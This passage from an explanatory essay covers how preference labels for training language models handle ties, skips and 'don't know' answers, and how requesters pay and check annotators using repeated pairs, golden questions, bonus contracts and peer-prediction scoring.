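She may also find that her criteria conflict, because one response is more accurate and the other is kinder. A tie would again mislead, since someone who cares mostly about accuracy would strongly prefer the first response. The requester can ask for a separate judgement on each criterion, or decide in advance which one comes first. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the second approach. Its annotators put correctness first and considered length, fluency and formatting only to separate responses that were otherwise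 equal.

Some workers refuse to label an item, perhaps because the content is disturbing or because they object to the question. A refusal gives the requester no information about the gap between the two options, but refusals aren't random. If the people most affected by a topic decline to label it, the remaining labels over-represent everyone else. The requester should record refusals and check who is missing.

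Finally, a worker may skip to save effort, which survey researchers call satisficing, or doing just enough to get by. She has no signal to report, and the remedy is to change how she is paid. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* cites a 1997 list by Krosnick and Fabrigar of reasons people answer "don't know", which includes satisficing. The list also includes two design problems, which are that people may not understand the question or may not know what the points on the scale mean.

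Skips can be informative even when nobody records the reason. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) analyses 2,999 consumer complaints that ten people sorted into product categories, with the option to abstain. They answered 97% of the complaints that were easiest for a statistical model to classify and 83% of the hardest. But individual annotators' answer rates ranged from about 75% to 97%, so a single skip may reflect the person as much as the item. These questions had right answers, so indifference and most conflicts between criteria can't explain the skips.

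### Ties in the preference model

The Bradley-Terry formula divides all the probability between two winners and leaves none for a tie. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967. They reasoned, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, that a judge can't detect a difference below some threshold of perception. The worker perceives the gap between two responses with some random error. If the perceived gap is larger than the threshold she picks the better-looking response, and otherwise she declares a tie. Writing *d* for the true gap in scores and ν for *e* raised to the power of the threshold, this gives

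$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+\nu}, \qquad P(y_2 \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{d}}$$

and a tie takes the rest. When ν is 1 the threshold is zero and the formula is Bradley-Terry again. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With a gap of 1, the first response then wins 47.5% of the time, the second wins 11%, and 41.5% of comparisons are ties. Bradley-Terry gives 73% and 27%.

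Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. With the same gap, and equal responses again tying half the time, the better response wins 39% of the time, the worse one wins 14%, and they tie 47%. When there is a winner, the odds that it is the better response are 2.7 to 1, as in Bradley-Terry, whereas Rao and Kupper's threshold raises them to about 4.4 to 1.

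*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that when a form has no tie button, workers who would have declared a tie choose at random. In the Rao-Kupper example, half of the 41.5% goes to each side, so the first response wins about 68% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to those labels gives a gap of 0.77 instead of 1. The error always makes preferences look weaker than they are. It can't exceed about 0.51 when ν is 3, so it is proportionally largest for close pairs. If workers break ties by picking the longer response, the labels favour longer responses, and a correction that assumes random choice won't remove that bias.

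Whether ties help in training depends on the preference model. Chen and colleagues had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They took the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimization, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the translations worse. When either tie model replaced Bradley-Terry, adding the tied pairs did not make the translations worse, and it kept the trained model closer to the one it started from. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) also reports that including a certain proportion of tied pairs improved reward models.

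Liu, Ge and Zhu also found that a tie model beat Bradley-Terry, but AI systems labelled their ties because human data with ties was scarce. In both this experiment and the translation one, a tie meant that two responses were close in quality. Neither experiment tested what happens when some ties come from workers who couldn't tell which response was better.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models. Draws made up 30 to 40% of the votes. Rating systems normally treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Leaving out those adjustments improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5 to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Draws were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1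 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a draw was.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. The two analyses may count "both bad" votes differently, which would also help explain the large gap between their overall tie rates. Tang's result is less of a problem for a reward model than it looks. Two correct answers to an easy question are little evidence of which chatbot is better overall, but they may well deserve equal scores.

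### What the forms offer

Requesters rarely offer a separate option for each kind of doubt. *Command A* (2025), the report on a business language model, describes a five-point scale on which annotators mark either completion as "much better" or "slightly better", or call a tie. Its win rate counts a tie as half a win. Factoring in the strength of preference didn't change how the models ranked, but the finer scale helped annotators feel confident in their answers.

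*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic voices in Indian languages, splits ties into "Both Good" and "Both Bad". Bradley-Terry ignores that distinction, but it would help a requester decide which responses to imitate. Raters also locked in an overall choice before comparing the same two voices on six separate qualities, which is a practical way to find conflicts between criteria. The 2026 audit that put correctness first offered "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge", so annotators who knew that both answers were wrong chose the same option as those who could not judge them.

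Many datasets record how strong a preference is, using labels such as "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn these labels into numbers. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers tried requiring the preferred response to outscore the other by more than 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The HelpSteer2 project instead gave stronger preferences two or three times the weight of weak ones. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose such numbers by intuition. They learn the cut-off points from the data, in effect giving Rao and Kupper's model several thresholds on each side, and predict the strength of new preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. Their middle category still includes both workers who find the responses about equal and workers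 who are unsure.

Response time is not an easy substitute for asking workers how strong their preferences are. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it this way on MultiPref, a dataset whose annotators also marked each preference as clear or slight and gave reasons. The measure worked poorly, perhaps because filling in the other fields took up much of the time.

### What surveys show about "don't know"

Pollsters have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. People with no opinion invent one if the option is missing, but people who have an opinion may use it to avoid thinking. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and argued against the option. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose it, and offering it shrank the sample without improving the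 quality of the remaining answers. Many survey organisations stopped offering it.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this advice on 4,810 Americans recruited through Prolific. Everyone could skip any of eight policy questions, and a random half also saw a "don't know" button. Without the button, only 10 of 19,240 responses were skips. With it, 15% of responses were "don't know" or skips, rising to 38.5% on the estate tax. A requester who lets workers leave a preference question blank but doesn't offer a "don't know" button will probably get very few honest skips.

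Both theories were partly right. Among people who knew little about politics, opinion on keeping the estate tax was almost evenly split without the button. With the button, only 39% of those who still gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, as you would expect if people without a view had been guessing. But better-informed people also used the button, and the balance of opinion among those who still answered barely changed. So some of the better-informed people who used it probably did hold a view and took the easier option. Across all respondents and issues, the average shift was about one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

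A middle option can hide doubt too. In a Pew Research Center experiment, the share of Australians who rated Chinese entertainment as average fell from 40% to 27% when "don't know" was offered. For *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith interviewed 3,113 people in Britain in 2008 about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. They asked everyone who chose the neutral answer whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or no real opinion. The vast majority said they had none. People who said they were interested in the subject were more likely to hide this, apparently because they felt they ought to have a view. An annotator hired as an expert may feel the same pressure and choose "tie" when she means "I can't tell".

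### Paying for the skip

The simplest payment for a skip is a fixed fee, but the fee has to fall within a narrow range. Suppose careful labels earn 12 cents on average, random clicks earn 6, and judging carefully takes effort the worker values at 4 cents. Some other check on the labels has to create the difference between 12 and 6. Suppose also that she has no preference on one pair in five, even after reading it. If the fee is below 6 cents, she does better to guess on those pairs. If she reads every pair and skips only those, she expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × fee − 4 cents per pair, which is more than she would get by skipping everything unread only if the fee is below 7 cents. The fee therefore has to be between 6 and 7 cents. If careful labels earn 10 cents and random clicks 5, both limits are 5 cents, and no fee gives her a strict incentive both to read every pair and to skip rather than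 guess when she has no preference.

A follow-up question after each skip slows down workers who skip to save effort, and can show why the others skipped. Requesters can easily adapt the British interviewers' question to ask whether the two responses are equally good, better in different ways, or hard for the worker to judge. But if only skips lead to an extra question, workers will learn to choose a label instead. The requester can avoid this by asking a follow-up after labels as well, or by paying for the extra time.

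Asking which way the worker leans is riskier, because it brings back the forced choice. Sturgis and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Malhotra and colleagues in which pressing neutral respondents to say which way they leaned did not significantly improve validity. Plain reminders have worked better. *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality* reports an online experiment in ten countries in which follow-up requests cut unanswered questions by up to 47% without harming data quality. Reminders are useful against lazy skipping, but a requester who wants honest skips shouldn't try to eliminate every skip.

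A written reason gives the requester the most detail but takes the worker the most effort. Workers who can't choose may pick a side to avoid typing, and workers who want the skip fee can paste in a sentence from a chatbot. Requiring reasons for a random sample of all answers, including both labels and skips, would at least make the added effort the same for both. No published experiment appears to compare these three ways of paying for skips on preference labels.

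## Test questions, repeated questions and bonus contracts

The skip fees in the last example worked only because careful labels earned 12 cents and random clicks earned 6. To pay different amounts for the two, the requester has to measure how carefully someone works without knowing the right answers.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues describe a worker by a single number, η (eta), the probability that she judges a pair carefully instead of flipping a coin. If η is 0.8, she judges about 800 of every 1,000 pairs carefully and flips a coin for the other 200. About 100 of those flips match the choice she would have made anyway, so her carelessness changes only about 100 labels, which makes it hard to detect.

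The requester can estimate η by comparing a worker's labels with an expert's, showing the worker some pairs twice, or mixing in pairs on which almost everyone would agree.

### Checking against an expert

An expert labels a sample of the worker's pairs and the requester counts how often the two agree. Suppose that on some pair the worker, when careful, favours the first response with probability *p*, and the expert favours it with probability *p*ₑ. Then

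$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac12\right)$$

A worker who guesses at random agrees with the expert half the time. Judging carefully raises that rate by *c*/2, but the worker does so only a fraction η of the time.

If *p* and *p*ₑ are both 0.6, *c* is 0.04. A fully careful worker then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and a worker with η = 0.8 agrees 51.6% of the time. If both probabilities are 0.9, *c* is 0.64 and the two agreement rates are 82% and 75.6%. Expert checks therefore separate careful workers from less careful ones tolerably well when the pairs are clear, but hardly at all when they are close.

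Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks this would take on four real datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where many pairs are close, the requester would have to check 100 to 500 labels per worker to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. Skywork's pairs are clearer and need far fewer checks. These are best-case figures, because the calculation assumes the requester knows exactly what share of people prefer each response. They are also rough, because Liu and colleagues inferred those shares from reward models, quality ratings and GPT-4's scores, without polling many people on each pair.

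If a worker labels 1,000 pairs a week and the requester assesses her weekly, an expert has to redo a large part of her work. As Liu and colleagues point out, a company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling. It would then need a way to check the experts.

Paying for agreement with an expert can also discourage workers from judging carefully. A worker with firm tastes might prefer the response the expert didn't choose on 60% of the pairs. Her average *c* is −0.2, so she agrees with the expert 40% of the time if she judges every pair carefully and 50% if she clicks at random.

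### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues prefer to show the worker some pairs a second time and count how often she makes the same choice. She is then her own standard, so unusual taste costs her nothing. A coin flip matches the earlier label half the time. A careful worker may also change her mind, and the model gives this a probability of δ/2. Together these give

$$P(\text{same choice}) = \frac12 + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

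With δ = 0.1, a fully careful worker repeats her choice 95% of the time, compared with 86% for a worker with η = 0.8. By this formula, the requester learns more from repeats than from expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than *c*, as it easily is for close pairs.

The formula treats a worker as careful either both times she sees a pair or neither time. If she instead decides each time whether to be careful, her two labels match more often than chance only if both are careful. η² then replaces η in the formula and the 86% becomes 79%, so repeated questions would make carelessness easier to detect than it is under the model.

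The assumption that δ is small is harder to defend. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered details about them, ten Prolific workers repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had first called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, and workers could also answer "about the same", which would count as a change. Still, if these workers were fully careful, a rate of 68% implies a δ of 0.64.

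A worker with δ = 0.1 who judges only 40% of the pairs carefully would also repeat her choice 68% of the time. The formula can't separate a careless worker from a careful one who keeps changing her mind, so the requester has to learn δ some other way, for instance from people whose care is not in doubt. (Inconsistency can also mean that the worker has no preference, which a later section takes up.)

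Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each worker's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per worker and at least 20 other items between a pair and its repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job adds only $250 to a budget of $5,000. Twenty repeats are enough to expose a worker who clicks at random on every pair, but too few to reliably catch one who does so on a fifth of them. With δ = 0.1 and a pass mark of 18 out of 20, a fully careful worker passes 92% of the time and a worker with η = 0.8 passes 45%.

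Adding more repeated questions won't catch a worker who follows a consistent shortcut instead of judging the responses. Someone who always picks the longer response will make the same choice every time she sees a pair, so the formula gives her 100%, higher than a careful worker who scores 95%. Always picking the response on the left also scores 100%, unless the requester swaps the two responses the second time. A worker can also score well by keeping a note of her earlier answers, or by using a chatbot that tends to answer the same way twice.

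### Questions almost everyone would answer the same way

A near-certain question is a pair of responses that has no answer key but on which almost every careful worker would agree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose using a reward model to find these pairs. The requester runs the model over the unlabelled pairs and converts each gap in scores into a probability that one response beats the other. A gap of about 9, for example, gives a probability of 99.99%. The requester then keeps the pairs whose probabilities are furthest from 50%.

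Test questions must have nearly certain answers, because on an evenly split pair the requester can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. They must also look like the other pairs, or workers will answer only the test questions carefully.

Liu and colleagues tested the selection method on six datasets. Among the 10% of pairs it was most confident about, a reward model from Skywork matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the datasets, and two other reward models gave similar results. Some of these comparisons were easier than ordinary human preferences. The UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4, and the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response from PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers suggest having experts check the selected pairs, which seems wise because a careful worker would otherwise lose marks wherever the reward model is confidently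 wrong.

The table compares the three kinds of check under the coin-flip model. The last column gives roughly how many checks the requester needs to tell fully careful workers from those with η = 0.8 while misclassifying at most one in 20 of each group.

| Check | Matches if η = 1 | Matches if η = 0.8 | Checks needed per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert; both favour a response with probability 0.6 | 52% | 51.6% | 170,000 |
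| Expert; both favour a response with probability 0.9 | 82% | 75.6% | 440 |
| Repeated pair, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Repeated pair, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64.4% | 1,900 |
| Near-certain pair; 98% of careful workers agree | 98% | 88.4% | 65 |

### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues compared near-certain questions with the attention checks common in surveys, which tell people which option to pick. They recruited 90 workers on Prolific and asked each to choose the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine pairs were test questions. For 45 workers, these were near-certain pairs. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt, telling them to select a particular response to get the bonus. All the workers knew that the bonus, worth half the base payment, depended on a test question that looked like the others.

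Workers who got both near-certain questions right were 92.2% accurate on the remaining seven pairs, and those who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate. With the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Near-certain questions therefore separated better workers from worse ones by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the instructed checks.

That difference of about 4 points is weak evidence. With 45 workers in each group and seven scored pairs per worker, it could easily be due to chance. Instructed checks also test whether workers notice an added sentence, which is different from judging the pair carefully. In one check, the required response was the harmful one, so a worker who judged the pair carefully but overlooked the sentence would fail.

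The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups could earn the same one. The other seven pairs were clear-cut too. The researchers chose them because a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 0.9. This let them score accuracy, but it left out the close and contested pairs that make preference labels hard to check.

### When workers can spot the test

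Workers share information, and test questions tend to recur. Suppose the requester has 50 test questions, shows ten of them to each worker, and gets three labels for every ordinary pair. After 100 workers, about 20 people have seen each test question and only three have seen each ordinary pair, so a group that pools its screenshots can tell them apart. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, shows that colluding workers can exploit the limited number of test questions in this way, and describes the attack as easy to carry out. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also warns that workers flag test questions when a small pool repeats. It cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels.

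Near-certain questions have an advantage here because a reward model can easily pick new ones from every batch. But workers don't need to collude to recognise an easy question. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs have an obvious answer. A worker who skims can get those 20 right and flip a coin for the other 80. Her true η is 0.2, but if the test questions all come from the obvious pairs, she appears fully careful. The coin-flip model rules this out by assuming that η is the same for every pair.

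There is some evidence that care on easy items doesn't carry over to ambiguous ones. In the rating data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, even people who passed attention checks and answered unambiguous items consistently still gave inconsistent answers elsewhere. They attribute this mostly to people having no settled preference, though selective effort would produce much the same pattern. Test questions with near-certain answers also can't catch a worker who reads everything carefully and misreports her view only on contested pairs.

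A requester can cover some of these gaps by combining checks. Repeating close pairs catches workers who skim and then answer those pairs at random. Including pairs in which the shorter response is plainly better catches workers who always pick the longer one. The two checks together still miss workers who judge the obvious pairs on their merits but pick the longer response whenever the choice would take thought.

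### Linear pay

*How Humans Help LLMs* uses a principal-agent model to turn these scores into pay. The requester (the principal) announces a payment rule. The worker (the agent) then chooses her η, and the requester sees only the results of *n* checks. The worker values money and dislikes effort, and she finds each further increase in care more burdensome than the last. The requester gains from careful labels and has to pay enough that the worker doesn't go elsewhere.

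The benchmark is what the requester could achieve by observing η directly. The requester would then choose the level at which a little more care is worth exactly what it costs, and pay the worker just enough to provide it. The question is how far a payment based on *n* noisy checks falls short of this benchmark.

Linear pay gives the worker a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to her score. For example, a worker might label 1,000 pairs a week, with effort that costs her the equivalent of 20η² dollars. The requester wants η = 0.9, expects δ to be 0.1, and repeats some of the pairs. A suitable rule is to pay her $3.80 plus $80 times the share of repeated pairs on which she makes the same choice.

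At 90% care, one more percentage point would take effort she values at about 36 cents. It would raise her expected share of matches by 0.45 points, which is also worth 36 cents, so she stops there. She earns $76.20 on average, or $60 after subtracting the value of her effort. If she clicked at random, she would earn $43.80.

The number of repeats makes no difference for a worker who cares only about her average pay. A single repeated pair would be enough, but she would get either $83.80 or $3.80 for the week. Most people would want extra money to accept that gamble, in an amount roughly proportional to the variance of their pay. Going from one repeat to 100 cuts the standard deviation of her pay from about $23 to about $2.35, which makes both the variance and the extra payment 100 times smaller.

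This is why the requester's shortfall from the benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under linear pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no other payment rule can improve on this rate. How informative each check is matters as well. The shortfall is proportional to 1/(*nI*), where

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

and *c* is 1 − δ for repeated pairs. At η = 0.9, *I* is about 2.4 if δ is 0.1 and 0.14 if δ is 0.64. If workers change their minds as often as those ten Prolific workers did, the requester needs about 16 times as many repeats to get equally close to the benchmark.

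### A bonus for passing

A pass-or-fail bonus is easier to explain to workers, but its shortfall shrinks more slowly than under linear pay, in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), because workers lower their effort towards the pass mark. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 divides the shortfall by 100 under linear pay and by only about 14 under a bonus.

Suppose the requester repeats 100 pairs and pays the same worker a $20 bonus, on top of a fixed wage, if she makes the same choice on at least 86 of them. A worker at 80% care (η = 0.8) matches on 86 pairs on average and passes about 57% of the time. At 90% care she passes 95% of the time, and at full care almost always. Going from 80% to 90% adds about $7.50 to her expected bonus and costs $3.40 in effort. Going from 90% to 100% adds about $1 and costs $3.80. If she cares only about her average pay minus the cost of effort, she does best at about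 90%.

Now suppose the requester repeats 400 pairs and keeps the pass mark at 86%. Luck affects the worker's score less, so she needs a smaller safety margin and lowers her care to about 87%. Her chance of failing falls only from about 6% to 3%. If she had stayed at 90%, it would have fallen to about 0.1%.

In general, the reward for a little more care follows a bell curve centred on the pass mark, which gets taller and narrower as the number of checks, *n*, grows. The worker settles above the pass mark, at the point where the reward has fallen until it only just justifies the extra effort. This point is about √(log *n* / *n*) from the pass mark, so she leaves a smaller margin when there are more checks. Her chance of narrowly failing therefore shrinks slowly as checks are added, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for it.

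Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier reached a much more favourable conclusion, that a pass-or-fail bonus is the best rule and its shortfall shrinks exponentially. But they assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, such as being 80% or 100% careful. People who label hundreds of pairs can reduce their care a little at a time, so the slower rate seems more realistic.

These rates describe what happens as *n* grows and don't show which rule is better with, say, 50 checks. Linear pay closed the gap faster in Liu and colleagues' simulations, but neither their paper nor the golden-questions paper compares the two rules on real workers.

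However, linear pay gives the requester less control over how careful a worker decides to be, as Liu and colleagues note in the golden-questions paper. Suppose effort costs a second worker twice as much, 40η² dollars. Under the linear rule above, she chooses 45% care (η = 0.45), half the level the requester wanted. A bonus for reaching a pass mark keeps workers with different costs at similar levels of care. With a bonus of $40 for scoring at least 86 out of 100, the first worker chooses about 92% care and the second about 90%.

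It does so only for those who think passing is worth the effort. For a third worker, who finds effort three times as burdensome as the first does, the effort of passing would outweigh the $40 she'd gain. She does best to give up and click at random, whereas linear pay would still lead her to take some care. Small bonuses have the same effect on everyone. The first worker would also give up if the bonus were 10% of her $76.20, about the size of the quality adjustment in the MRMR project.

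Both rules reward only what the checks measure. Under the linear rule, someone who always picks the longer response gives the same answer on every repeated pair and earns the maximum of $83.80 for almost no effort, while the careful worker gets $60. More repeats would only make the careful worker's pay steadier. To make the shortcut unprofitable, the requester has to change what workers are paid for, for example by basing part of the pay on near-certain pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse.

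## Paying workers for agreeing with one another

Requesters often buy labels for the same pair from several workers. They can then check each worker's labels against the others', without an answer key, an expert or special test questions. Peer prediction is the general name for schemes that pay a worker according to how her reports relate statistically to other workers' reports.

### Why paying for a match fails

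The simplest scheme is output agreement, the matching rule from the poem example. Suppose a requester uses it to compare a new chatbot, A, with an old one, B. A's response is better on 90% of the pairs, and a careful worker's signal is right 80% of the time. Workers know these figures and can tell the two chatbots apart by their style. (For questions of taste, "better" can mean "preferred by most careful workers", and the arithmetic stays the same.)

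Suppose a worker reads a pair and prefers B. Workers correctly prefer B on 8% of all pairs and mistakenly prefer it on another 18%, so the chance that B is better is 8 in 26, or 31%. A second careful worker will say B with probability 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 38%. If a match pays 10 cents, the first worker expects 3.8 cents for reporting B and 6.2 cents for reporting A, so she reports A. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the requester never learns where the old chatbot was better.

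With workers this accurate, honesty is an equilibrium under output agreement only if each chatbot is better on at least 20% of the pairs. Even then, two honest workers match 68% of the time and earn 6.8 cents a pair, while two who always report A earn 10 cents.

### Scoring a forecast of the other worker's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem in ratings of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so paying for agreement would discourage her from reporting her bad experience. The paper proposes treating each report as a forecast of someone else's. The requester calculates what one worker's report implies about a second worker's report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule like the one in the bridge example.

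In the chatbot example, a report of B implies a 38% chance that the second worker says B, and a report of A implies a 22% chance. Under the bridge rule, reporting B earns 62 cents if the second worker says B and 85 cents if he says A. Reporting A earns 39 cents if he says B and 95 cents if he says A. A worker who prefers B expects 76.3 cents for reporting B and 73.5 for reporting A. A worker who prefers A expects 83.1 cents for reporting A and 80.2 for reporting B. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the workers don't have to do this arithmetic themselves.

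But the requester needs to know what the workers believe. Suppose the requester wrongly thinks B is better on 30% of the pairs. Reporting B then becomes a forecast of 58%, and reporting A becomes a forecast of 26%. A worker who prefers B still has a forecast of 38%, which is closer to 26%, so she earns more by reporting A. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings, or asking workers for any private information before they see the item. If tastes differ systematically, the requester also has to model each type of worker.

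Honesty isn't the best-paid equilibrium either. Two workers who always report A earn 95 cents each, while honest workers average 81. Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that this problem is unavoidable when two workers answer a single two-option question and report only their labels. To make honesty worthwhile, the rule must pay a worker more for matching the other's label than for mismatching it, whichever label the other reports. It is then an equilibrium for both workers to always report A, or for both to always report B. Honest workers earn a mix of the two matching payments and some lower payments for mismatches, so at least one of these equilibria must pay more than honesty.

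### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, got round this by using several questions. Their scheme pays for agreement on a shared question and subtracts agreement across different questions. In its simplest form, a worker's points for pair *j* are

$$\text{points} = \mathbf{1}[x_j = y_j] - \mathbf{1}[x_j = y_k]$$

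where *x* stands for her reports, *y* for the other worker's, and *k* is some other pair. Each bracket counts as 1 if the reports match and 0 if they don't. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's own version takes the subtracted term from her reports on other pairs, which gives the same average over a batch if each report counts equally often.)

In the chatbot example, honest workers report A on 74% of pairs and B on 26%, so the expected points are as follows.

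| Worker prefers | She reports | Chance of a match, same pair | Chance of a match, different pair | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 38.5% | 26% | +0.125 |
| B | A | 61.5% | 74% | −0.125 |
| A | A | 78.4% | 74% | +0.044 |
| A | B | 21.6% | 26% | −0.044 |

A worker who always reports A matches an honest worker 74% of the time on the same pair and 74% of the time on a different one, so she averages zero. A worker who flips a coin also averages zero, because her report is unrelated to either pair. If both workers always report A, they match every time on both pairs, and each earns 1 − 1 = 0.

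*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that no other pair of strategies earns more expected points than honesty. The proof uses a table called Δ (delta), with an entry for each combination of two workers' signals. Each entry is the chance that the workers have those signals on the same pair, minus the chance that they have them on two different pairs. Here the entries are +0.032 for A and A, +0.032 for B and B, and −0.032 for each mixed combination. The workers' expected points are the sum of the entries for which their reports match. Honest workers' reports match for exactly the positive entries, so their expected points are about 0.065, the largest sum possible.

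The scheme is therefore strongly truthful, meaning that honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. The only other equilibria that can pay as much are those in which workers report honestly but swap the labels, which here means that both report the opposite of every signal.

If *p* and *q* are the two workers' accuracies and *h* is the share of pairs on which A is better, the honest average is

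$$2\,(2p-1)(2q-1)\,h\,(1-h)$$

Extra accuracy therefore earns a worker more, but only slightly more when one chatbot nearly always wins. If careful judgement takes effort worth 4 cents, each point must be worth at least 62 cents when *h* is 0.9, and $5.61 when it is 0.99.

Scores also depend a lot on luck. Shnayder and colleagues suggest reducing the noise by averaging the subtracted term over all the available questions. Even with this averaging, if two careful workers label the same 100 pairs, each earns about 6.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. A careful worker would score below zero, the average for someone clicking at random, roughly 6% of the time.

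Her reward also depends on the other worker's effort. If he flips a coin on half the pairs, her expected points halve, and if he never reads anything, she has no reason to read either. Universal laziness is still an equilibrium, though it pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that any chance, however small, of comparing a worker with a trusted, honest rater removes this equilibrium if the requester pays enough. For example, if trusted raters supply 5% of the comparisons and everyone else is lazy, a point has to be worth more than $12 to cover 4 cents of effort.

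### When there are more than two answers

Many forms let workers say how strong a preference is. Suppose there are three answers and Δ looks like this:

| | A much better | A slightly better | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A much better** | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| **A slightly better** | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| **B better** | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

If only exact matches count, honest workers earn the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.16 points. If both instead report "slightly better" whenever they prefer A, they also earn the two entries of +0.02, for a total of 0.20, so they earn more by not reporting how strong their preferences are.

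Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement mechanism removes this temptation by changing what counts as a match. Two reports match if their entry in Δ is positive, so "much better" and "slightly better" now match. As before, the requester pays one point for a match on the same question and subtracts one for a match across different questions. Honest workers earn the sum of the positive entries on average, 0.20 in this example, and no strategy can earn more. A worker who ignores the responses still averages zero, since each row and column of Δ sums to zero.

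This property, called informed truthfulness, means that no strategy pays more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the responses pays strictly less. It is weaker than strong truthfulness because some lies by workers who do read the responses may pay as much as honesty. In the example, the first two rows have the same pattern of signs, so a worker earns as much if she never distinguishes "much better" from "slightly better". A requester who wants to train on the strength of preferences would be giving workers no financial reason to report it.

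Shnayder and colleagues checked how common these patterns are in 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other's work. Exact matching would have been strongly truthful for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three. Correlated agreement avoided the problem of indistinguishable answers in roughly half of the 104 questions they examined.

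The requester needs to know only the signs in Δ, which is much less than Miller and colleagues' method requires. With two possible answers and workers who tend to agree, the signs are obvious. Otherwise, the requester can estimate them from half the questions and use them to score the other half. Workers can't gain by distorting the estimate, because the signs that honest reports produce are the ones that allow the highest pay. But the number of questions needed for a given precision grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

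### Paying for information

Mutual information measures how much one worker's reports reveal about another's. With a good measure of it, a worker can't raise the mutual information by altering her reports without knowing the other's. If she randomizes or merges answers, it falls or stays the same. Kong and Schoenebeck used this property to design a general method that pays each worker the mutual information between her reports and another worker's. Correlated agreement is a special case. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that its expected score is the total variation mutual information, the sum of the positive entries in Δ.

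Shannon's measure, the best known, is harder to use because no fixed number of questions gives an exactly unbiased estimate of it, according to *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026). Kong (2019) avoids this problem in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* with a measure based on the determinant of a table. With two possible answers, the determinant is the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells. In the chatbot example, both workers prefer A on 58% of pairs and B on 10%, and each kind of disagreement occurs on 16%. The determinant is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.032.

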